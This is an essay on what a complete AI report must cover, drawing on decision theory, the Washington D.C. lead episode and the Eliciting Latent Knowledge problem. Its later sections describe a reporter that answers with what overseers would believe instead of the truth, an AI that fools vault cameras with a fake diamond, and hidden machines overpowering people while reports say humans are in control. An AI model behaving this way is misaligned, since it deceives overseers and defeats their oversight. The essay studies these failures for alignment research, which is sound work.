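# Defining What a Complete AI Report Must Cover

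## What a requirement to report everything has to define

One way to oversee an AI system, here called the model, is to require it to report everything important it knows about a decision, including things nobody asked about. The overseer is the person, team or automated grader that requires the report, judges it and sets the reward or penalty. Nobody can judge whether a report is complete without first defining which features of the world it should cover, in how much detail and over what period.

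Suppose a city wants a new disinfectant for its drinking water, and a model proposes one. The overseer, a small team at the water utility, has a list of three yes/no questions: whether pathogens will stay within limits, whether by-products (compounds that form when a disinfectant reacts with organic matter) will stay within limits, and whether the cost will stay within budget. The model truthfully answers yes to all three. But its world model (its internal description of the world) also tracks the mineral scale inside the city's old lead pipes, and it predicts that the new disinfectant will dissolve the scale and release lead. No question on the list concerns scale, so the report omits the predicted lead release, which the team would want to know about most.

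Something similar happened in Washington, D.C., without AI. In November 2000 the Washington Aqueduct, which treats the city's water, switched from free chlorine to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, to reduce by-products. They fell by an estimated average of 47%, according to *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine*, a 2004 page from the US Environmental Protection Agency. But years of heavy chlorination had left an insoluble lead scale inside the lead service pipes, and after the switch the scale began to dissolve, according to *EPA Lead and Copper Monitoring Results* from DC Water, the city's utility. From June 2002 to December 2004, more than a tenth of household samples exceeded 15 parts per billion of lead, the level at which federal rules require action.

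*Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water*, an EPA fact sheet from August 2007, attributes the elevated lead to a combination of the lead pipes themselves, the high chlorine doses of the 1990s, low and fluctuating pH, and the switch to chloramine. It also dates the first excess earlier than DC Water does, to monitoring between July 2000 and June 2001. Thomas Jacobus, the Aqueduct's general manager, told The Washington Times (2004) that "nothing in the literature indicated it would happen." By his account, nobody at the Aqueduct was withholding information. In the invented city, the model does have the information, and whether the team receives it depends on what the team has required the model to report.

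### States, propositions and a count

Most of the vocabulary needed here comes from decision theory. Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) defines a state of the world as a description of it "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", and an event as a set of states. For disclosure, it helps to make explicit that a description depends on the variables chosen, so a world state here is one full way things could be, as far as a chosen set of variables can describe it. A proposition is a claim that is true in some world states and false in others. It can be treated as the set of states where it is true, which Savage calls an event. The outcome space is the set of world states that a disclosure requirement distinguishes, and its grain is how finely it divides the possibilities. The required list contains the questions or propositions on which the overseer demands a report.

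An omission is information that the model has and the requirement covers, but that the report leaves out. By this definition, the missing information about pipe scale is not an omission, because the model met a requirement that was too narrow to include it.

Requiring a report to state every truth is impractical because there are too many. Three yes/no variables, one for each item on the team's list, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 world states. A proposition is any set of these states, so there are 2^8 = 256 propositions. Adding a fourth variable, for lead, doubles the states to 16 and raises the number of propositions to 2^16. In general, n yes/no variables give 2^n states and 2^(2^n) propositions. Exactly half of the propositions are true, whichever state is the actual one, because each state belongs to half of the sets.

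| Yes/no variables | World states | Propositions | True propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 128 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 2,147,483,648 |

Completeness cannot mean listing every true proposition. Even in a crude description of a waterworks with ten variables, the number of true propositions has 308 digits. Most of them are of no interest to anyone, such as "either pathogens exceed the limit or the cost is within budget".

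Savage compares a world that consists of a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten, with a smaller world that consists only of the one brown egg among them. "The brown egg is rotten" describes the smaller world completely, but in the larger world it is true in 2,048 of the 4,096 possible states. The smaller world still covers every state of the larger one, but it groups together states that differ only in the other eggs.

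This is the water team's situation. "Yes, yes, yes" is a single state in its eight-state space, but two states in the sixteen-state space, one in which the scale holds and one in which lead reaches the taps. Savage mentions another way to shrink a world, which is to drop states that a person regards as virtually impossible. If the team had considered a release of lead and dismissed it as too unlikely, its space would also have been too small. Evidence about the probability could then have corrected the mistake, but such evidence does not help a team that has not distinguished the two states.

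### Questions as partitions

A report can be far shorter and still be complete. The logicians Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990), in *Partitioning Logical Space*, treat a question as a partition of the set of possible worlds, which divides it into non-empty cells that do not overlap and that together cover every possibility. Each cell is a proposition that gives one possible complete answer. A yes/no question has two cells. Asking several questions at once combines their partitions, so the team's three items make eight cells. Groenendijk and Stokhof show that any non-trivial question is equivalent to some collection of yes/no questions, so a long enough list of yes/no items loses nothing in principle.

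Naming the true cell settles every proposition that the partition can express. Each such proposition is a union of cells, so it is true if it contains the true cell and false otherwise. A model that answers four yes/no questions correctly has therefore settled all 65,536 propositions in the sixteen-state space.

Groenendijk and Stokhof extend this to relations between questions. One question entails another when every cell of the first fits inside a cell of the second, so any complete answer to "Who walks in the garden?" also answers "Does Mary walk in the garden?" The trivial question has a single cell, and every other question entails it. The most demanding question entails all the others, because each of its cells contains exactly one possible world. They gloss it as "What is the world like?", which is the question an overseer asks by requesting everything without supplying a list.

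The question probably has no answer. It looks definite in the formal theory only because the theory takes the set of possible worlds as given. Savage considers treating the entire past, present and future of the universe as the world for every decision. His main objection is that this idea is vague and probably can't be made precise without losing its universality.

Suppose a model could meet a requirement to report everything about a water system by giving the position of every particle in it for the next ten years. The report would be complete at that level of detail, and the truth about lead would follow from it, but it would be useless. Groenendijk and Stokhof's entailments apply to what a person knows only if she also knows everything that logically follows from it. They state this assumption in passing, and no human overseer meets it. In one of Savage's examples, a person who knows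 perfectly well what π is can be uncertain about its decimal expansion, even though logic alone determines every digit.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the AI version. It describes a system that guards a diamond and predicts what its cameras will show. The system's predictor might have a separate variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "inside a robber's pack". Translating the first description into the second requires checking the locations and sorting them into the human's options (a correspondence map, in the simplest case). Without that step, the human has a complete description but still cannot tell where the diamond is.

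Background knowledge matters as well as reasoning power. Groenendijk and Stokhof define a "pragmatic" answer relative to an information set, the possibilities a given person has not ruled out. A proposition completely answers a question for her if adding it to what she already knows leaves only one possible answer. Suppose the model reports that the new disinfectant will lower the water's capacity to oxidise other materials. That may settle the question about lead for a corrosion chemist who knows what kind of scale lines the pipes, but it doesn't settle it for the water team. The requirement therefore has to specify answers that this particular overseer can recognise as answers.

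Their treatment of relevance transfers less well. If a statement answers a question and adds something more, they count the addition as strictly irrelevant to that question. This is reasonable in conversation, where the person asking usually knows what she wants to find out. But by this rule, the release of lead is irrelevant to the three-item list, so a model that gives only strictly relevant answers will leave it out.

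### Variables, grain, horizon and forecasts

A requirement to report everything thus needs an outcome space, and someone has to make several decisions to get one.

The most obvious thing to define is which variables the report must cover. When Washington switched from free chlorine to chloramine, checking only that the new disinfectant served the old one's intended purposes would have missed corrosion control, which nobody had intended chlorine to provide. For five weeks in the spring of 2004, the Aqueduct went back to free chlorine, as it did every year, and the utility sampled homes with lead service lines during that time. At two sites that EPA singled out, lead was up to ten times lower under chlorine than under chloramine. The agency warned against firm conclusions from so little data, but its experts already suspected that chlorine had been acting as a form of corrosion control.

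The requirement also has to define the grain of each item, meaning how detailed it must be. For example, the federal limit of 80 parts per billion for trihalomethanes, one regulated group of by-products, applies to a running annual average. According to EPA, the highest quarterly average in 2006 was 46 parts per billion, while the highest single sample was 85. A report on averages would have put the by-products within the limit, while a report on single samples would have shown a reading above 80. For lead, DC Water explains that the limit of 15 parts per billion applies to the 90th percentile of "first-draw" samples, which mostly reflect the fixtures near the tap. The second draw captures lead from the service pipe. A report that includes lead can therefore still miss high levels in a tenth of the homes, or much of the lead from the service pipe. In Washington, the first-draw measure did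 show the problem, but it could have missed it.

The time horizon is easy to forget because ordinary sentences leave it out. In Savage's theory, events are timeless, so any date has to be part of the event's description. "Lead stays within limits" is therefore not yet a definite proposition, but "lead stays within limits in every six-month monitoring period until 2035" is. By DC Water's dating, lead first exceeded the limit about nineteen months after the switch, so a requirement that covered only the first year would have produced a truthful report that lead stayed within limits.

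Finally, the requirement must say whether it covers facts, forecasts or both. It is a fact that the pipes carry a certain kind of scale, and a forecast that the new disinfectant will dissolve it. If the requirement covers only facts, the model can report the composition of the scale and leave the team to work out what follows, which the team may well fail to do. A model that is uncertain about the future cannot name the true cell. The closest it can come is to give a probability for each cell, and the probability of any proposition is then the sum over the cells where it is true. Sixteen cells take fifteen numbers, because the probabilities must add up to one. Four separate percentages, one for each item, would not be enough, because they don't show whether the dangers tend to occur together. With ten variables, the full forecast takes 1,023 numbers, while the facts take ten answers. Few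 overseers will want all of those numbers, so a requirement on forecasts needs a threshold, such as how probable a release of lead must be before the model has to mention it.

Forecasts about a proposed action are also hard to represent as a partition. The team's questions are conditional, such as whether lead will stay within limits if the city adopts this disinfectant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* uses the example "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" and says it is unclear what the true exhaustive answer would be. If the two answers are "if Ann comes, Bill comes" and "if Ann comes, Bill stays away", both are true whenever Ann stays at home, so they overlap and do not form a partition.

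Savage's treatment of actions can avoid this problem. He defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to every state. In his example, a cook must decide whether to break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into a bowl of five good ones, and does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Savage includes that unknown in the state. There are then four states, because the egg is either good or rotten, and one rotten egg either would or would not spoil the omelet. In the same way, what the disinfectant would do to the scale can be a variable that has a value whether or not the city goes ahead. This restores the partition, but it assumes that there is always a fact about what each act would lead to, and it requires someone to have thought of the question about the omelet.

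### Small worlds

Savage did not believe that anyone could think of all such questions. Taken to its extreme, he says, the proverb "Look before you leap" would have a person survey every policy for the rest of her life, against every possible state of the world, and choose one now. He calls this utterly ridiculous, and adds that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. The proverb "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" describes what they do in practice. They confine their attention to a world small enough that they can look before they leap within it. In this sense, people pose every decision problem they solve in a simplified space. Savage admits that he cannot formulate criteria for choosing that space. He thinks the choice is a matter of judgment and experience, on which people in practice largely agree.

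Later writers have been more cautious about that last step. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads Savage as limiting his whole theory to cases where a person can examine beforehand the implications of every piece of information she might receive. Binmore argues that this is impossible in science because nobody can guess which state spaces will seem reasonable in future. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, observe that most interesting decision problems do not come with a state space or an outcome space. In their theory, people choose among programs, and the state space is as subjective as the decision-maker's probabilities and tastes. If they are right, an overseer and a model that face the same choice about the same water may work with different spaces, and the problem does not determine which of them the report should use.

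*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) holds that a space that is too small can matter, because considering more can change a person's choice. On this view, a sensible deliberator enlarges her small world as she goes. The paper contrasts this with an ideal it attributes to Savage, in which her valuations already implicitly account for whatever she has not spelled out, so spelling it out cannot change her choice. The known drawback of enlarging the small world along the way is a kind of inconsistency, since she may commit to one act when further thought would have recommended another, and the two together would guarantee a loss. The paper treats this as harmless because nobody who has committed to the first act would go on to take the second.

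For oversight this seems the more realistic picture, because there is little reason to think that people who have never considered pipe scale properly discount for unlisted trouble in old pipes. If the team's satisfaction with three yeses had already included such a discount, adding a variable for lead would not have changed its choice until some evidence about lead came in. Washington also shows that a larger space can reveal new options as well as new dangers. Going back to chlorine would have meant more by-products, and EPA warned that it might trade one public health problem for another. In 2004 the authorities instead kept chloramine and added orthophosphate, which coats the inside of the pipes, and lead fell below the action level. The information about scale was decision-relevant, meaning that learning it could change what the overseer chooses, and adding orthophosphate was an option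 that made no sense to anyone who was not thinking about scale.

### Specifying coverage by a list of questions

Ontology engineers face a similar problem when they decide what an ontology must cover, and they have an established method for it. In the broad sense, an agent's ontology is the set of basic categories and variables in which it describes the world. In ontology engineering, an ontology is a written, formal account of the classes and relations in some subject. Engineers often decide its coverage by writing down questions that the ontology should be able to answer, known as competency questions. Keet and Khan (2024), in *Discerning and Characterising Types of Competency Questions for Ontologies*, trace the practice to a 1996 paper by Uschold and Gruninger. They have collected 438 such questions. A typical one, for an ontology of African wildlife, is "Which plant parts do warthogs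 eat?"

Keet and Khan distinguish five types of question, two of which matter for disclosure. A scoping question marks out the subject, and need not be answerable or precise enough to put into a formal language. A validating question must be both, because it tests whether the finished ontology has the right content. Overseers tend to write scoping questions and use them as if they were validating ones. For example, "Is the water safe?" only marks out a subject. A report can pass or fail a validating question such as "Will the 90th percentile of first-draw lead samples stay at or below 15 parts per billion in every monitoring period until 2035?"

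The comparison also reveals two hazards. Keet and Khan argue that a question the ontology's language cannot express can never be used for validation, so it does not belong among the validating questions. That rule suits an engineer, but an overseer who applies it to her list will remove whatever she does not know how to make precise, which may be exactly where the trouble is. They also observe that a yes/no validating question can test whether the ontology contains some piece of knowledge, which is different from testing whether that knowledge is true. Similarly, checking that every item in a report has an answer does not establish that the answers are true.

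A more basic problem is that competency questions test an ontology only against a list of questions, and the method includes no check that the list covers the subject. Keet and Khan warn that incomplete or ambiguous questions may lead to incomplete ontologies. They also cite a survey in which engineers mostly reported writing and refining their questions iteratively. Water regulation has also developed iteratively. Some years after lead reached the taps in the Washington episode, EPA proposed requiring utilities to get state approval before changing their treatment. It also added the missing question to its guidance by telling utilities to study corrosion control before introducing chloramine.

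### Three gaps

An overseer can be ignorant of something important in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

She may not know the answer to a question she has already asked. For example, the water team has an item on its list about pathogens because it does not know whether they will stay within limits. In the terms used above, this is ordinary uncertainty, where she has the partition but does not know which cell is true. If the model answers honestly, she learns the answer. If it leaves the item blank, she can see that and penalise it.

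She may not have thought to ask whether the new disinfectant will release lead. Everyone on the team knows what lead is and that the city has old pipes, and would immediately understand the sentence "the new disinfectant will dissolve the scale and release lead". They have the vocabulary to divide the "yes, yes, yes" case by whether lead is released, but they have not done so. Jacobus's remark about the literature describes a gap of this sort, shared by a whole profession. Economists and logicians call this unawareness and distinguish it from uncertainty. A person who is unaware of a possibility assigns it no probability, high or low, because she does not have it in mind. She needs a new question on the list, because even honest answers to the existing ones cannot help her here.

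Or she may lack the concept she needs to ask the question. Then no combination of the variables she has can distinguish the states that matter, and a reminder won't help until she learns something new. The chemistry in Washington comes close to this. The federal rule on lead rested on the conventional understanding that Pb(II) compounds dominate the scale inside pipes. In Washington's pipes, the scale had largely turned into lead dioxide, a Pb(IV) compound that dissolves very little as long as the water stays strongly oxidising. Someone relying on the conventional understanding could have put lead on the list, asked whether the pH was right for controlling it, and still missed the problem, because pH was not what had kept the scale from dissolving. The useful reply would have been that her question assumed the wrong kind of scale, but a form with only "yes" and "no" boxes could not record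 that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a reply that denies something the question presupposes a corrective answer, and notes that most theorists do not count it as a direct answer.

In Washington, a specialist could have supplied what the rule lacked, because chemists had the concept of lead dioxide. But a model's world model may contain distinctions that no specialist has a word for. The same fact can also fall into different gaps for different people. A release of lead is an open question to a corrosion engineer who has asked about it and an unasked question to the water team. It is not yet a question at all to someone who has never heard that water can dissolve metal.

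## When the model and the overseer describe the world in different terms

The water team wrote its list in its own terms: pathogens, by-products and cost. The model's world model may not have variables for these. It may track dissolved ions, the energy needed to break up a layer of scale, or quantities that nobody has named. Before the model can answer "Will pathogens stay within limits?", its description of the world must be translated into the team's, and the list does not specify how.

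### Two world models and a map

The overseer's world model has four parts, (S, P, Ω, O). S is the set of world states she can distinguish, where a state may be a whole course of events. P is a probability distribution over S that describes how likely she finds each state before she observes anything. Ω is the set of things she might observe, such as lab reports or video. O is a function that assigns to each state the observation it would produce. The model's world model has the same form, (S′, P′, Ω, O′), but only Ω is sure to be the same in both. The two world models may differ in which states they include, how likely each state is, and which states would produce a given lab report.

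The correspondence map c: S′ → S translates each state in the model's ontology into a state in the overseer's. If S′ describes the waterworks atom by atom, c has to group atoms into pipes, microbes and so on. One more function gives her language its meaning: Answer(q, p) takes a question q and a probability distribution p over S, and returns the right reply. The honest reply to q after observations ω is then

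IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

In the formula, the model first computes the probability of each of its own states s′, given ω. The map then converts these into probabilities over S, adding them up wherever several model states correspond to the same overseer state. Finally, Answer turns the result into a reply.

A different formula often gives the same replies:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

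This is what the overseer would conclude from ω if she reasoned perfectly within her own world model. It does not contain c, and it uses nothing the model knows beyond the observations.

For an ordinary disinfectant, the two formulas may agree every time. But suppose traces of the new one stay in the sample bottles and keep killing microbes on the way to the lab. In the team's world model, a culture comes out clean exactly when pathogens in the pipes are within limits, so HumanAnswer after a clean culture is yes. In the model's world model, the culture comes out clean either way, so the result gives no information about the pipes. If the model put the chance of pathogens exceeding the limit at 60% before the test, it still does, and IntendedAnswer is that they probably will. The team could therefore get the wrong answer even though it asked the right question in words both sides understand.

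HumanAnswer amounts to an indirect map, c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)). It goes from a model state to the observations that state would produce, then to what the overseer would infer from them. If contaminated pipes and clean pipes would both yield a clean culture, the intended map c still distinguishes them, but c\* maps both to "clean pipes".

A training process that favours simple rules might well select c\*. A system needs P and O to compute HumanAnswer, and these are only as complicated as the overseer's picture of the world. It needs c to compute IntendedAnswer, and c may be far longer. The comparison is not settled, because c and the model's world model together imply most of the overseer's world model. Including c therefore shortens the description of the overseer's world model, which offsets part of c's length.

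### When the map loses information, and when there is no exact map

The team's original list has an exact map, c, which deletes the model's fourth variable, scale. This merges the model's sixteen states in pairs into the team's eight.

Entropy measures how much information this deletes. If the scale has a 0.3 probability of dissolving, independently of the other three variables, the loss is −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7, or about 0.88 bits. At a probability of 0.5, it would be one bit. If the scale tended to dissolve in the same states where by-products stay low, the loss would be smaller, because the answer about by-products would already provide some of the information. At a probability of 0.01, the loss would be only 0.08 bits even though the lead would be just as poisonous, because entropy measures how much information c drops, not whether the team would have wanted it.

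Other pairs of ontologies don't nest. Suppose the team sorts a hundred pipes by metal, while the model sorts them by whether their scale dissolves when the water becomes less oxidising (the numbers are invented):

| | Scale dissolves | Scale holds |
|---|---|---|
| Lead pipes | 30 | 10 |
| Iron pipes | 20 | 40 |

No rule for translating the model's two classes into the team's two metals is correct for every pipe. The best rule translates "dissolves" as lead and "holds" as iron, and it gets 30 pipes wrong. In Groenendijk and Stokhof's terms, the model's partition does not entail the team's, because one cell of the model's partition contains pipes of both metals. A description with all four classes would allow an exact translation, but a model can use it only if it has information about the metal. A model that predicts lead at the tap well from the scale alone may never have needed to represent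 the metal.

A map that returns probabilities is still possible. In the table, a pipe whose scale dissolves is lead with probability 60%, and a pipe whose scale holds is lead with probability 20%. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed such maps for a related problem, which he calls an ontological crisis. A programmer defines an agent's goal as a utility function U on the states of an old ontology O₀ (here O₀ and O₁ are whole ontologies, not observation functions). The agent then adopts a better ontology, O₁, but U is not defined on the states of O₁. For example, a goal about temperature may be defined by the movement of atoms, and a quantum ontology may not include atoms as basic objects. de Blanc's map φ takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over states of O₀, so the agent can evaluate a new state by translating it back and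 applying U.

He wanted φ to depend on the structure of the two ontologies, not on how their states are labeled. His criterion adds a second map in the reverse direction and seeks the pair of maps that lets each ontology simulate the other as accurately as possible. For instance, translating a state from O₁ into O₀, applying an action there and translating the result back should predict what the action does in O₁. The two ontologies should also predict the same sensor readings. The criterion sums the errors, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted distributions, and a search program adjusts both maps to make the sum small.

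He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It mapped the new middle position to the old second and third with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other position, as most people would expect.

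The goal's position at an end of the corridor matters. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position, the same φ would have given a utility of 1 to the new fourth position and 0.496 to the middle, and it is not clear that the programmer would have meant this. The middle position, mapped to the old corridor and back, returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, so the round trip is also less accurate than de Blanc suggests when he calls its matrix close to the identity. He describes the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies.

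The criterion has a deeper limitation that matters for oversight. In the corridor, the shared sensors and movements link the two ontologies. But if two states of the old ontology could be swapped without changing any sensor reading or any transition between states, the criterion would score the correct map and the map that swaps them equally. A real diamond and a perfect fake, watched by a camera, could be two such states.

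### Two reporters for one vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an AI system operates the sensors and actuators in SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. The system searches over long sequences of actions. For each sequence, a learned predictor uses the camera footage so far to predict what the cameras will show, and people judge whether the predicted footage looks good. The system then carries out a sequence they judged to look good. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, and its predicted footage would look as good as that of a sequence that keeps the diamond safe. But the predictor could only get that footage right by somehow representing the replacement.

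Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train it on cases easy enough for people to know what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases. A direct translator is a reporter that works out the values of the human's variables from the predictor's, and so computes IntendedAnswer. A human simulator is a reporter that uses only the footage and the actions to infer what a person would believe after seeing them, and so computes HumanAnswer. Both give the same answers on easy cases, so they have the same loss, the error score that training minimises. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistake.

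One way to get more informative training data is for someone to operate the vault herself, tamper with the camera in ways that would fool an observer, and label the results from her own knowledge. This would rule out a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that draws the best conclusions available within human concepts, because the operator's trick was itself a human idea. AI assistants could teach people more science so that they could stage cleverer tricks, but the predictor may have learned things that people could not discover with any feasible amount of science. Christiano and colleagues even suppose that people could adopt whichever world model predicts best. That model might still contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people who adopted it would no longer know how to label the cases.

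The difficulty depends on how the two ontologies differ. Christiano and colleagues describe a lower-level mismatch, in which people think in terms of solid bodies and fluids and the AI thinks in terms of atoms. They consider this case useful for simple examples but don't think it is very likely. In a higher-level mismatch, the AI uses abstractions that people lack and leaves out the ones people care about. It might predict how a society will behave from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants.

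They worry most about "messy" mismatches, which fit neither description and may involve nothing that a person would recognise as an abstraction. Their evidence in 2021 was that researchers could recognise some of the structure inside large language models but couldn't recognise a good deal of it. They allowed that the models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had located yet, and they estimated that finding the right map accounts for between 5% and 50% of the remaining difficulty. The hundred pipes are a less messy case, because the model's classes have a short description in English.

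### An impossibility theorem and its limits

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the argument that training cannot distinguish the two reporters. It represents the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph of random variables with arrows for causal dependence and special nodes for the agent's decisions and its reward. Training covers some set of probability distributions over these variables, and deployment may involve others. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward on each of them. Its answer is honest if the answer gives the value the agent finds most probable.

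That definition of honesty is too weak for a disclosure requirement. Under this definition, a model that assigns a 0.3 probability to the scale dissolving is honest if it answers "no" when asked whether the scale will dissolve. Friedl and colleagues chose single answers over probabilities because current language models mostly make plain assertions.

They also assume that the true diagram and the agent's subjective diagram contain the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. They acknowledge that this sets ontology mismatch aside. In the terms used above, c is trivial, so their result concerns an easier problem than the one the water team may face.

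The proof compares two goals that an agent might acquire. One is to give the true answer, as far as the evidence allows, and the other is to give the answer that the evaluator will believe. If the evaluator never makes a mistake on the training distributions, the same behaviour is optimal for both goals there. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore robustly capable throughout training, and a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce it. On any distribution outside training where the evaluator does make mistakes, this agent will repeat them. For the water team, training might cover the older disinfectants, for which lab cultures are reliable, and the new disinfectant would be the distribution on which the evaluator fails.

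A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict these mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because an honest answer would lower its reward. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent's answer doesn't influence anything else that affects the reward. It would not cover an adviser whose reward depends on how the city's water turns out.

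In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues say their main result rules out any feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour and with certainty produces an honest agent". Both qualifications narrow the claim considerably. Because of "with certainty", the theorem shows only that such a strategy can fail to produce an honest agent, not how likely it is to fail. A strategy that produced an honest agent 999 times in a thousand would be consistent with the theorem.

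"Depends only on agent behaviour" leaves room for strategies that look inside the network. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods as future work, and Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that information beyond behaviour seemed necessary. They tried several penalties on a reporter's internal workings, and found a possible failure for each:

- Penalising complexity should hurt the human simulator, which has to contain an entire human world model. But that cost is fixed, while the cost of direct translation grows with the size of the predictor's world model and may overtake it.
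- Penalising computation should also favour direct translation, which can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. It fails if reasoning within the human world model is cheap enough on the training cases. They considered this the most hopeful of the early proposals.
- A reporter that reads the predicted footage is suspicious, because the predictor settles where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show. Penalising reliance on late steps would exploit this. But suppose a robber disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. What people will believe is then settled before the truth is, and a reporter in a hurry can answer from that.

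The theorem is also narrower than the abstract's wording suggests. It applies only to indifferent strategies, formally defined as those that, for all the developers know, may produce either of two agents. Ordinary training on behaviour is biased towards some solutions. If developers learned that these biases reliably favour direct translation in networks of a certain kind, their strategy would no longer be indifferent, even without examining the networks' internals. The theorem's force depends largely on the premise of indifference, and how far that premise holds for real training is an empirical question. The proof does show that a perfect record in training is not sufficient evidence of honesty.

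### Many interpretations fit the same answers

A logician can object that the choice between two reporters is too optimistic, because even an honest translator might assign the wrong meanings to words. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns something to each of its words. Training a translator on the overseer's answers is a search for an interpretation of the network that makes those answers true, and there are usually many. In one of them, "diamond" refers to the network's representation of diamonds. In another, it might refer to the representation of eggs, with the other words reinterpreted so that the answers stay true. Speakers of a foreign language can correct a translator who misunderstands them, but a network's translator gets no such correction.

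Correct labels only weakly constrain how a phrase is interpreted. In the simplest case, an interpretation of "lead release" picks out one of the 65,536 propositions in the sixteen-state space. Correct labels for ten of the states leave six undecided, so 2^6 = 64 interpretations fit every label. With ten yes/no variables there are 1,024 states, and labels for a thousand of them still leave 2^24 interpretations, or nearly 17 million. The intended interpretation is among these, but the labels don't single it out, and the unlabelled states are the unfamiliar ones that the overseer most needs to hear about.

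Gödel's completeness theorem makes the worry worse, because it guarantees that any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. A translator could therefore work out what the overseer expects to hear and then construct an interpretation that makes it true. It would give the same answers as a human simulator, but all of them would be true under the interpretation it had constructed.

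One reply is that few physical things have exactly the same structure, so most accidental dictionaries should fail as examples accumulate, and a preference for simple rules should eliminate many of the rest. This argument works well against the dictionary that confuses diamonds with eggs, but less well against the translator that fits its dictionary to the overseer's expectations. That translator follows a general rule, and more of her labels would only confirm it.

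Christiano and colleagues' criteria for failure suggest another reply, although they were not answering this objection. They count a wrong answer as a failure only if the question is straightforward, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the AI understands the question and knows better. An AI that can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case involving the word "diamond" understands the word in Christiano and colleagues' sense. Such an AI already has the information that selects the right dictionary, so the remaining problem is the original one of making the reporter use it.

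A model can predict well without representing the diamond in much the way people do, even though both are dealing with the same diamond, because two systems can track the same thing by quite different means. For example, one might track lead in the water through the chemistry of the pipes, and another through clinic visits and sales of bottled water. Both could predict well, but a rule for reading "lead" out of the first would be useless for the second.

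The most constructive response is to examine how the network works instead of treating it as raw material for an interpretation. Developers could train the translator on the judgments of experts who study how networks work internally. They could also follow the network through training and note when each variable first appears and what it responds to at that point. The idea comes from the philosophy of language. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because people gave the planet that name in 1846 and passed it on. The name's role in a theory might not have been enough to fix its meaning. A translator trained on experts' judgments would still inherit their systematic errors, and the proposal works only if those experts can interpret large networks.

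### The same list under two translations

Formally, a yes/no item on the required list is a function q from the overseer's states to "yes" and "no". The model's states are in S′, so the model must answer with the composite q∘c, which translates a state with c and then applies q. De Blanc built his agent's new goal the same way, as U∘φ. Changing c changes what the model must report, even if the item's wording stays the same.

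For the item "lead stays within limits", one map might classify the model's states by how much lead is in the water people drink, and another by what the official first-draw samples will show. The two could agree through years of monitoring. Then the model predicts a state in which the samples stay at 12 parts per billion while water that has stood in the service pipes carries 40. The answer "yes" is now false under the first map but true under the second. Under the second map, "yes" also answers the item fully, so leaving out the lead in the service pipes is not an omission.

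The team can narrow the gap by writing a more exact item, and this probably works well for something as familiar as lead. But each word the team adds also needs a translation, and the words are least reliable in states unlike any that people have labelled. The team cannot write out c because it has no list of the states in S′. If the model supplies c, the model's answer determines what the requirement covers.

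## Whether a list in human terms is enough

The correspondence map will leave out most of what the model tracks, no matter who writes it. If the water team has no concept of pipe scale, none of its items can mention scale, and neither will the honest answers. One argument for why this matters less than it seems is that events people cannot understand are only a problem if they have consequences people do understand, so a report on those consequences is enough.

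Suppose the team adds an item it understands, "lead at the tap stays at or below 15 parts per billion". The model predicts from the state of the scale that lead will reach the taps. The map deletes the scale but keeps the lead, so the answer for this item is no, and the team rejects the disinfectant without learning about the scale.

In other cases the overseer lacks more of the model's concepts. Suppose the model tracks bacteria and she has no concept of them. The translation would tell her only that Alice is sick, and that sickness comes and goes unpredictably. If she had no concept of sickness either, Alice's cough would be a random event. Or suppose the model's plan involves machines too small for anyone to see. In the overseer's terms people are in control, so the translated answer to "Are we in control?" could be a confident yes, even though in the model's terms the machines could easily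 overpower people, and computers built out of the machines are steering the future.

A list in human terms may be enough because the overseer can put off judging the machines. For now she needs to stay safe, keep thinking clearly and keep her options open, and she can ask about all three in words she already has. If all three hold, she or her successors will eventually learn about the machines and can decide what to do about them. The machines could prevent this only by hurting people, disturbing their thinking or taking away their options. This argument assumes that her AI is roughly as capable as any AI working against her. Christiano and colleagues think there is "a good chance" that answers to questions people already understand would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, but they have not proved it.

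The argument works only if the overseer has listed the consequence, the consequence occurs within the period the report covers, and it does not look like chance when described in her terms. Whatever the report leaves out must also not have changed the judgment she will later rely on.

### Someone has to list the consequence, with a date

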